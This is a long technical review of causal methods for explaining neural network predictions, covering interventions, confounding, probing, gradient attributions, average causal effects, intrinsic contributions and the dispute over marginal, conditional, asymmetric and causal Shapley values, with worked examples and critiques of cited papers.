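# Causal explanations of neural network predictions: attributions, causal feature learning and causal scrubbing

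## Correlation, intervention and the network as a causal model

A causal explanation of a neural network's prediction identifies something that would have changed the prediction if it had been different. Researchers look for such explanations by intervening, which means changing one thing, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Attribution methods mostly alter single features of the input, such as pixels or words, and score each feature's contribution. Other methods alter a human concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal feature learning groups images by their effect on some response, so that the groups can serve as high-level causes. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about the network's internal computation by replacing whatever should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true.

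The question arises because nobody writes the rules by which a network reaches its answers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. An activation is the number that one unit computes on a given input, or the vector that a whole layer computes. The final layer produces scores, such as one for each category of image or one for each word that might come next in a text. The loss is a single number that measures how bad those scores are, and training adjusts the weights a little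 at a time to reduce it.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for every token position. Its layers add to these vectors instead of replacing them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ−1) is what arrives from the layer below and h′(ℓ) is the same thing after the attention step has made its addition. The attention step consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the various positions in the text, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. Heads therefore move information around. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. The running total is the residual stream,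 and apart from some rescaling it equals the original token vectors plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far. This suits experimenters very well, because they can take one term out of the sum, or swap it for another, and let the later layers compute on the result.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal model is a set of variables together with a function that computes each one from its direct causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models*, such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and to determine the truth or probability of counterfactual claims. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. In the model, this means replacing the function that computes X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged.

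Seeing that X = x and setting X = x can justify different expectations. Rain is likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) uses this example but mistakenly puts the probability of rain after the intervention at zero, which would mean that moving the needle prevents rain. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other.

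A confounder can also turn a real effect upside down. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows this with real patients, using figures that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. Doctors treated 700 people for kidney stones, half by open surgery and half through a small puncture, with these success rates:

| | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
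| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The bottom row gives P(success given treatment), and the puncture wins. In both rows above it, surgery wins. The confounder is stone size. Of the patients with larger stones, 77% had surgery, against 24% of those with smaller ones, and larger stones are harder to treat by either method. P(success given do(treatment)) is the success rate if everybody had the same treatment, so each stone size has to count in proportion to its share of all 700 patients, which is 51% for smaller stones and 49% for larger:

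P(success given do(surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 0.83

P(success given do(puncture)) = 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 0.78

The ranking of the two treatments has reversed. The calculation is right only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and we cannot tell from these records whether that is true. A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets which treatment.

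### Why a network is an unusual causal system

A trained network is already a causal model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the activations as the variables, the network's calculations as the functions, and the inputs as coming from outside, from whatever range of prompts or images the researcher wants to explain. Anyone who has the weights knows every function exactly and can carry out any intervention exactly, by overwriting an activation partway through and letting the rest of the calculation run. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

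Medicine also has to live with what Zhang and colleagues call the "fundamental problem of causal inference". A patient either gets the treatment or does not, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. Comparing today's headache, with aspirin, to last week's, without it, is no way out, because today's might have gone away by itself. With a network, one simply runs the same input twice, once with the intervention and once without. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the point that for a given input and a given intervention the activations and output are always the same, so the difference between the two runs is the effect. (When a chatbot picks its next word at random, it does so from the finished scores.)

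Confounding can mislead researchers who only observe a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the example of a chat model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations at one layer predict its refusals very accurately. An earlier layer may encode something else that influences both those activations and the refusals, in which case the correlation doesn't show that the later layer affects refusals. But the researcher can settle this by setting the activations and checking whether the refusals change. Hidden confounding is therefore not what makes networks hard to explain, though it is a major worry for causal inference in medicine.

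They are hard to explain because the complete causal account is useless. Geiger and colleagues observe that, at the lowest level, researchers already have every causal fact about a network in hand. For a large model, these are billions of multiplications, and nobody understands anything better for having read them. A useful explanation has to be far smaller, and making it smaller involves choices. They show up in the standard measure of a component's importance, the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define for an input x and a component z as

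m(x given z = z₁) − m(x given do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value of z in the ordinary run, z₂ is the replacement value, and m is a number the researcher calculates from the output. The answer is exact once all the symbols have values, but someone has to choose those values.

The obvious candidates for z are the parts that engineers built (neurons, attention heads and layers), but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that these are not a network's natural divisions. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, while whole layers seem too coarse. For z₂, researchers use zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input with a different correct answer. These are different experiments, and some put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues,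 2025) shows, in theory and by experiment, that common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution, so the resulting explanation may not fit the network in normal operation. The choice of x matters because a component may affect the output on only some prompts. The measure m could be the probability of the correct word, the gap between the scores of two words, or the loss, and a component that looks important on one measure may look minor on another.

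### Information that a network has no use for

Researchers can also examine what information a network's activations contain without intervening on them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

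Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could detect a property that a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One set of networks trained on about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. A second set trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone.

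Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy was only about 63%, still above chance, and whether tense had varied in training still made almost no difference. Ravichander and colleagues also created an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Although the "c" did not affect the answer, a probe could detect it in the activations well above chance.

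None of these experiments intervened on the activations, so they do not prove that the trained networks made no use of tense. They do show that finding information with a probe is not enough to infer that the network depends on it. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues treat a successful probe as evidence that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not as evidence that the layer computes refusal. Supporting the latter claim requires changing the activations, for instance by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run.

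### Gradients are very small interventions

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. It is the effect of do(pixel = current value + ε), divided by ε, as ε shrinks towards zero. Saliency maps for image classifiers use these gradients to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Mueller and colleagues class saliency maps as correlational methods, which seems too harsh, because a gradient is computed from the network's functions and not from correlations between features in the data.

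The main weakness of gradients as causal explanations is that they measure only the effect of very small interventions. Suppose a unit outputs the smaller of x and 1, and x is currently 3. A small change to x doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A saliency map would therefore omit x even though the output depends entirely on it.

### Three questions that look alike

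Someone who asks why a model made a prediction may want to know which inputs caused it, which features cause the outcome in the world, or which internal steps led from input to output. The answers can contradict each other. If a hospital trains a network on the kidney-stone records, with treatment as an input but not stone size, a well-trained network will predict a 78% probability of success for surgery and 83% for the puncture.

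Changing the entry from "surgery" to "puncture" raises the predicted chance of success by five points, so the treatment does cause this prediction, and an attribution method that reports this effect is correct. According to the adjusted figures, however, the puncture lowers a patient's actual chance of success by about five points. A patient who took the attribution as medical advice would choose the worse operation, but the mistake would lie in that reading, because the attribution describes only the network. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An attribution that highlights the fingers accurately explains such a model's predictions but does not show what distinguishes a fish.

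Neither answer explains the network's internal steps. As Barez and colleagues note, a saliency map can identify the influential regions of an image without showing how the model represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer. Two networks could respond identically to every change of input and still compute their answers in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues describe a corresponding shift in researchers' questions, from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a general class of problems.

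### Necessary, sufficient, and the single case

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation, which replaces the component's activation with an uninformative value. To test sufficiency, they run the network on an input that does not produce the behaviour, patch in the component's activation from a run that does, and check whether the behaviour appears. This sufficiency test is weaker than the definition, because the rest of the network is still running and may contribute to the behaviour.

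*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a small example in which tests for necessity and sufficiency give different results. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. When X is 1, setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1 because B is still 1, so A is not necessary. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes Y to 1, so A is sufficient. The same is true of B. A researcher who only ablated units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If Y were 1 only when both A and B were 1, each unit would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

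The example also shows that an average effect can reveal little about individual inputs. Setting A to 1 always changes the output when X was 0 and never does when X was 1. If X is 1 on nine inputs out of ten, the average effect is 0.1, although the effect on each input is either 0 or 1.

Joshi and colleagues separate the two kinds of claim in the same way. An experiment over many prompts can show that changing certain activations raises the rate of refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish what change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request. They regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the claim names the exact activations and their new values, because anyone can rerun the prompt with those values and check the result. It is fair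 for claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if its activations had marked the request as harmful. Whether that is true has no definite answer until someone has established which change in the activations would mark the request as harmful.

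## Measuring the effect of changing one input

The simplest intervention on a network is to overwrite one of its inputs. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) based an attribution method on this operation and presented it as the first to start from causal principles.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected that, in earlier methods, an input's score depends on the values of the other inputs. One such method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. Their example is the function y = ab. If the baseline is 2 for both features and a is 3, then a's score is about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value both times. But the scores seem to describe the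 function fairly, since raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to y when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted instead to measure the effect of a averaged over the values that b usually takes.

### The average causal effect

The method first eliminates the hidden layers. Each unit is a function of the layer below, so substituting these functions into each other leaves the output as a function of the inputs alone, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ). Causal modellers call this marginalising out the hidden variables. It preserves how the output responds to the inputs but discards the intermediate computation.

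The average causal effect of setting input i to the value α is then

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y given do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output when xᵢ equals α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of the first term over values of xᵢ spread evenly between its lowest and highest. In y = ab, suppose b averages 10 and a ranges from 0 to 4. The first term is 10a and the baseline is 20, so a = 3 scores 10 whatever the value of b in a particular example. A positive score means that this value of xᵢ raises the output above what a typical value would give. The scores need not add up to the output, unlike Shapley values, which the next section covers.

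### Computing it

The obvious way to estimate the first term is to set input i to α in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rejected this as slow, and as too noisy when there are many inputs. The second objection seems wrong, because the error of the average depends on the number of examples and the spread of the outputs, not on the number of inputs.

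They approximated the network near the average input instead. Let μ be the list of input means, with α in place i. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)·(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

where ∇f is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. On average x equals μ, so the middle term vanishes and leaves

E[y given do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HC)

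C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Tr(HC) is the sum of each entry of H times the matching entry of C. Since xᵢ no longer varies, its row and column in C are zero. The other entries are the covariances in the training data.

The function y = abc shows why the covariance matters. Suppose b and c each have a mean of zero and their covariance is 0.5. Running the network on the average input gives 0 for every value of a, as if a had no effect. The correction adds 0.5α, which is exactly right in this case.

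Computing H for a large network is slow, but the method needs only the curvature along the directions in which the inputs vary. It can estimate that curvature by running the network on inputs slightly to either side of μ. For a digit classifier with four hidden layers, this cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. The last step fits a polynomial through the results for several values of α, so later queries take almost no time.

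The approximation is accurate only if the network is roughly quadratic over the range of the data. The derivation also assumes smooth activation functions, but one of the networks in the experiments used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so H misses the bends in the hidden layers. Averaging over real examples is safer, and a few thousand runs of a network that small take only moments on today's hardware.

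Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step. If the output at one step becomes the input at the next, setting one input changes the later ones, so the means and covariances from the training data no longer apply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore replay every training sequence with the value set, let the network generate the later inputs, and calculate the means and covariances from the resulting sequences.

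### What the experiments found

The most informative experiment used simulated sequences of at least ten numbers. The first three scatter around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest scatter around 0 in both. A tiny recurrent network learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. The method gave the first number a score of 0.48, the second 0.72 and the third 0, while Integrated Gradients gave all three a positive score. As a check, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed the prediction 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it 9 times, and replacing the third never changed it.

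So the network had learned to do without the third number, and the causal attribution detected this although nothing in the data suggested it. The paper explains the positive score from Integrated Gradients by correlations between the inputs. Correlations can't fully explain it, because Integrated Gradients gives zero to any input on which the function does not depend. The positive score implies that the third number affects the output somewhere between the baseline and the actual input, but never by enough to change a prediction.

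The order of the other two inputs depends on the measure. Changing the first number altered far more predictions than changing the second, which is the reverse of the attributions' order. But changing the second raised the average test error slightly more (to 0.01072, against 0.01068 for the first and 0.01059 when nothing changes). Even changing the first number altered only 0.2% of predictions, presumably because the second carries nearly the same information.

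The remaining experiments are closer to illustrations. One used a network trained on NASA flight recordings to compare just one flight, in which the plane slid on a slippery runway, with one normal flight. The plane's acceleration, pitch and roll over the seven seconds before the slide had strong effects on the network's output, in line with the flight recorder report. In a network that generates handwritten digits, the method identified one control variable that rotates the digit and another that scales it, and the generated images confirmed both.

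### When inputs affect one another

The calculation keeps the other inputs' means and covariances fixed, whatever value xᵢ takes. This is correct if the inputs correlate only because of common causes outside the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images by imagining a painter who can colour one patch oddly without changing the neighbouring pixels.

The assumption that inputs don't affect one another holds within an ordinary feedforward network, where nothing connects the input slots, but it is often false of the things those inputs represent. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education, and both affect job role. The 2019 method changes status while holding the other two fixed, so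 it measures only the direct effect. If status influenced the prediction only through education and job role, it would score zero, and someone auditing the model for unfairness might conclude that status made no difference.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to train a different network, with added connections among the inputs that follow a causal graph supplied by the researcher. On simulated data in which an input W affects the outcome only through two others, Z and X, the error in the estimated total effect of W was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the 2019 method. For Z, the older method was slightly better, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.05. On data about signalling proteins, the new method's average error was 0.22 and the older method's was 0.71. These errors measure how far the estimates are from effects in the world, so they don't show that the 2019 method misdescribed the network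 it was explaining. For a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, Reddy and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves and asked GPT-3.5 to check the arrows, so the graph is a weak basis for establishing the true effects.

### Effects that cancel

An average effect can be zero for an input that matters on every single example. Let a network compute the XOR of two fair bits, so that y is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Then

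E[y given do(x₁ = 0)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

E[y given do(x₁ = 1)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

The baseline is also 0.5, so both values of x₁ score zero, and by symmetry so do both values of x₂. Yet flipping either bit always changes the output. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1, so the effects cancel in the average. A better approximation would still give scores of zero, because the true average is 0.5.

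If x₂ is 1 nine times out of ten, the two averages become 0.9 and 0.1, so x₁ now has a large negative effect even though the network hasn't changed. The score therefore depends on both the network and the inputs the researcher averaged over.

Statisticians know this problem from partial dependence plots, which date from 2001 and show a model's average output as one input takes different values. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) discusses how these plots relate to causal attribution. When the other inputs keep their usual distribution, the plot matches the first term of the 2019 formula. A later variant, the individual conditional expectation plot, draws a separate curve for each example. For XOR, half of the curves would rise and half would fall.

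### Estimating effects from recorded inputs

Khademi and Honavar's method is for models whose weights are secret. It collects the model's inputs and outputs, treats each input in turn like a medical treatment, and estimates its effect with statistical tools made for observational data such as patient records. These tools reweight the examples until that input no longer correlates with the others.

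They repeated the simulated task with 1,000 sequences and what they say was a network from the 2019 experiments. All six of their estimators found strong effects for the first three numbers. The earlier paper had found that the network ignored the third number, yet they describe their results as agreeing with it. Four of the six estimators also gave the twelfth number, which is pure noise, a p-value of 0.04, below the 5% threshold they had set.

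The problem is probably in the data. The first three numbers are always all near 1 or all near −1, so there are almost no examples in which the third differs from the other two, and reweighting can't make up for that. Khademi and Honavar assume that one can feed the model any input, so they could have settled the question by setting the third number to −1 and observing the output. Because their method relies on recorded examples instead, it reintroduces confounding that researchers can normally avoid when studying a network. The method makes sense for someone who has only a log of past predictions.

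The six estimators also disagreed about a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and voice recordings. Their estimates for age ranged only from 15.2 to 16.8, but those for one measure of vocal irregularity ranged from −4,804 to +23,826, and both extremes were statistically significant. Khademi and Honavar advise trusting the effects on which the estimators agree. Agreement may not be a reliable guide, however, because all six also agreed about the third number in the simulation.

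### Cutting connections between units

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024), Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues intervened on the connections inside an image classifier rather than on its inputs. For one class, such as the digit 3, they cut each last-layer unit's connection to the class in turn. They count a unit as critical if this significantly lowers the class score over a set of images (a t-test at the 5% level). They then go down a layer, cut each unit's connections to the critical units above it, and repeat until they reach the input.

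The resulting lists of critical units are stable. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the connections by random amounts instead of cutting them, 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, masking less than a fifth of a class's critical units made accuracy on that class collapse. Half of the critical units amounted to at most 3.8% of the network on average. The accuracy curves do not include a comparison with masking equally many randomly chosen units, so it is hard to say how unusual the critical units are.

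The test also has trouble with XOR, because it measures the average change and can miss a unit that raises the score on half the images and lowers it on the other half. On ImageNet, the method identified which parts of a photograph matter about as faithfully as competing methods did, and it was more stable when the images were noisy. Its main contribution is the map of units. Ahmad and colleagues had not yet tried the method on transformers.

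### What an input adds of its own

Other work measures how much of an input's influence originates with that input. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three trains, where a delay to train A delays B, which delays C. B's intrinsic contribution is the part of C's delay that would disappear if B added nothing to the delay it inherited from A.

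Formally, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Substituting these functions into one another makes the last variable depend on the noise terms alone. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, put a network's output ŷ at the end of the chain and define

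φ(I) = Var(E[ŷ given the noise terms in I]) / Var(ŷ)

which is the share of the output's variance that the noise terms in the set I account for. The intrinsic contribution of input j is the increase in φ when j's noise term joins the set. It depends on what was already in the set, so they average over the orders in which the terms could join. One version uses every order, as Shapley values do, and the other uses only orders in which causes come before their effects.

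This method handles the XOR of two bits. Knowing one bit leaves the expected output at 0.5, so φ is 0, and knowing both makes φ 1. Whichever bit is added second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each bit one half. However, the score has no sign, so it doesn't show which value of a bit raises the output.

An intrinsic contribution can also give credit to an input that the network never uses. Suppose the second input is an exact copy of the first and the network uses only the second. Overwriting the first doesn't change the output, but its intrinsic contribution is 1 and the copy's is 0, since the copy adds nothing of its own. Janzing and colleagues point out that if the researcher leaves the original out of the causal model, the copy gets the credit instead. An intrinsic contribution therefore depends on both the network and the researcher's causal model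 of its inputs.

In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumed that inputs do not affect one another, though they may share hidden common causes. Saha and colleagues later allowed inputs to affect one another but assumed no hidden common causes. Medical measurements often violate both sets of assumptions, because they affect one another and share hidden common causes.

Saha and colleagues tested the scores by setting the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and adding up the changes in the output, so a lower total is better. On simulated data, their two versions tied with six of the seven rival methods. On the fuel data they scored 2.52 against 2.72 for the best rival, and on American criminal-justice records about 5.2 against 5.5. These leads are small, and the test overwrites inputs directly and ignores the causal graph, so it doesn't show whether the method correctly separates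 inherited from intrinsic influence. In the simulated data, both versions gave a score near zero to an input that affects the outcome only through two others. Saha and colleagues count this as expected, but the copied input shows that an input shouldn't score low just because it acts only through others.

### Causes of a single prediction

The newest work, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026), looks for the actual causes of one prediction instead of using averages. A set of inputs is an actual cause if changing those inputs would alter the outcome, possibly while certain other inputs stay at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set meets this condition. On this definition, each bit in the XOR example is a cause of every output.

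Changing one input can also change another. In the main example, a network rates a loan applicant with high income and high expenses as high risk. In the causal model, income affects expenses, so setting income to "not high" also sets expenses to "not high", and the network receives two changed inputs. The 2019 method would have changed only income. The search covers every combination of causes and fixed inputs, but it computes bounds on the network's output to rule out whole groups of combinations at once.

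In a case study of the American food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. Across the experiments, 68.7% of the predictions had more than one minimal cause, so there is often no single answer to what caused a prediction. The method needs someone to supply a correct causal model with yes-or-no variables. It handled models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per prediction, far fewer than the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit.

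## Shapley values and the dispute over correlated inputs

Shapley values, the best-known attribution scores, come in several versions that divide credit for a prediction differently when one input copies another, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which version is right. Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In attribution, the inputs are the team members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction.

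### Dividing up a prediction

Suppose we start out knowing none of the inputs, so that our best guess at the output is its average, and then learn them one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are present, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

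*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. An input that never changes v scores zero, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal scores.

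Like intrinsic contributions, Shapley values are averaged over orders, so they can be nonzero even for inputs whose effects cancel. In the XOR example, each bit's Shapley value is 0.25 when the output is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0.

### What it means for an input to be absent

A network can't run with an input missing, so computing v(S) requires filling in values for the inputs outside S. Take a network that receives x₁ and x₂ but simply outputs x₁. The two inputs are always equal. They are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and they are both 1 on the input we want to explain. With neither input present, the expected output is 0.5. With x₁ present, it is 1, whether or not x₂ is present too. The dispute is about v({x₂}), the expected output when only x₂ is present.

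Conditional Shapley values draw x₁ from the cases in which x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ is always 1 too, so v(x₂) = 1 and

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Marginal Shapley values draw x₁ from its overall distribution and disregard x₂. Then v(x₂) = 0.5 and

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Causal Shapley values draw x₁ from the distribution it would have if someone set x₂ to 1 in the world. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₁ becomes 1 as well, and each input gets 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, then setting x₂ doesn't affect x₁, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.

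### The case for marginal sampling

The copied input comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who argue for the marginal version. They separate the features of a real object, such as a patient's age, from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. In the world, age may affect blood pressure, but anyone can type in a different age and leave the blood pressure entry alone. An intervention on the program's inputs therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution:

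E[output given do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, other inputs)]

The right-hand side is marginal sampling. It requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not a causal graph of the world. But conditional values give x₂ a score of 0.25 although the network ignores it, and Janzing and colleagues regard that as a plain error.

SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular, defined its scores with conditional sampling but used marginal sampling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal sampling was the correct method and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse. This view has gained support, at least in software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, use marginal sampling by default.

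The experiments in the 2019 paper add little to the argument. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models and compared both versions with a "true" attribution, each input's coefficient times its distance from its mean. The marginal version came much closer, but for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was circular.

### Inputs that never occur

To calculate v(x₂) by marginal sampling, the software has to run the network on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. This matters more than it may seem. Consider any network f that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when both are 0. On the input (1, 1), the marginal score of x₁ works out as

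φ₁ = 0.25 + [f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)] / 4

The conditional score is 0.25, so the entire difference comes from the network's outputs on two impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues found that marginal sampling from American census data can also produce impossible inputs, such as a person who is both "never married" and a "husband".

Nothing in training makes a network behave sensibly on such inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model could therefore be right on all real data and still get highly misleading scores. It also describes how researchers exploited this by taking models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, and changing their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The marginal score for the sensitive feature vanished, although the models still used it for every real person.

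That attack seems to me the most damaging objection to marginal values, but a related example is less clear-cut. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) compares a model with an altered version that has similar behavior on real data and similar conditional scores, but a marginal score of zero for sex. If the altered model ignores the entry for sex and gets the same information from other inputs, zero correctly describes what it computes. In the copied-input example, a network that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ get the same conditional scores. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the sensor for x₁ breaks needs to tell the two networks apart, but an auditor who wants to know whether decisions carry information about sex may not.

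*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise concludes that the right choice between the two versions depends on the application. For example, *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, a brain-imaging study, favors conditional values because its purpose is to learn about the brain. It notes that marginal sampling treats the size of each brain region as if one could change it independently of the others.

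Conditional values require a second model to describe how the inputs depend on one another (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). They can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains a model's estimate of mortality risk for a 40-year-old by comparison with a 35-year-old. The marginal score for age was 0.10, but the conditional score was −0.26, as if being older were protective. Some of the orders add the blood magnesium level before the age. This person's level suggested somebody older than 40, so adding the true age lowered the expected risk. The conditional score correctly describes the information that age adds, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of ageing.

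One way to avoid the dispute is to score correlated features as a group. Every version gives x₁ and x₂ a combined score of 0.5, and the versions differ only in how they split it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Adding causes in the world

Frye and colleagues object to the requirement that equally informative inputs get equal scores. They argue that if one input is known to determine the other, one might want to give all the credit to the cause. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional sampling but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, the only permitted order is x₂ then x₁, so x₂ gets 0.5 and x₁ gets nothing, even though x₁ is the only input the network uses.

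Asymmetric Shapley values don't require a complete causal graph. For a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, native country and race causally precede the other inputs. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional Shapley values, but under the asymmetric version it had the largest score, which accounted for about 3% of the network's accuracy. This is probably because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary version divides the credit between sex and those inputs.

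In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) kept the symmetry and instead changed the sampling, applying do() to the features in the world. They show that asymmetric values can be unstable. In the XOR example, declaring that the first bit precedes the second, even though it has no effect on it, changes the asymmetric scores from 0.25 each to 0 and 0.5. Asymmetric values also don't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence.

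The versions treat the copied input as follows, with the score of x₁ first and that of x₂ second:

| Version | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

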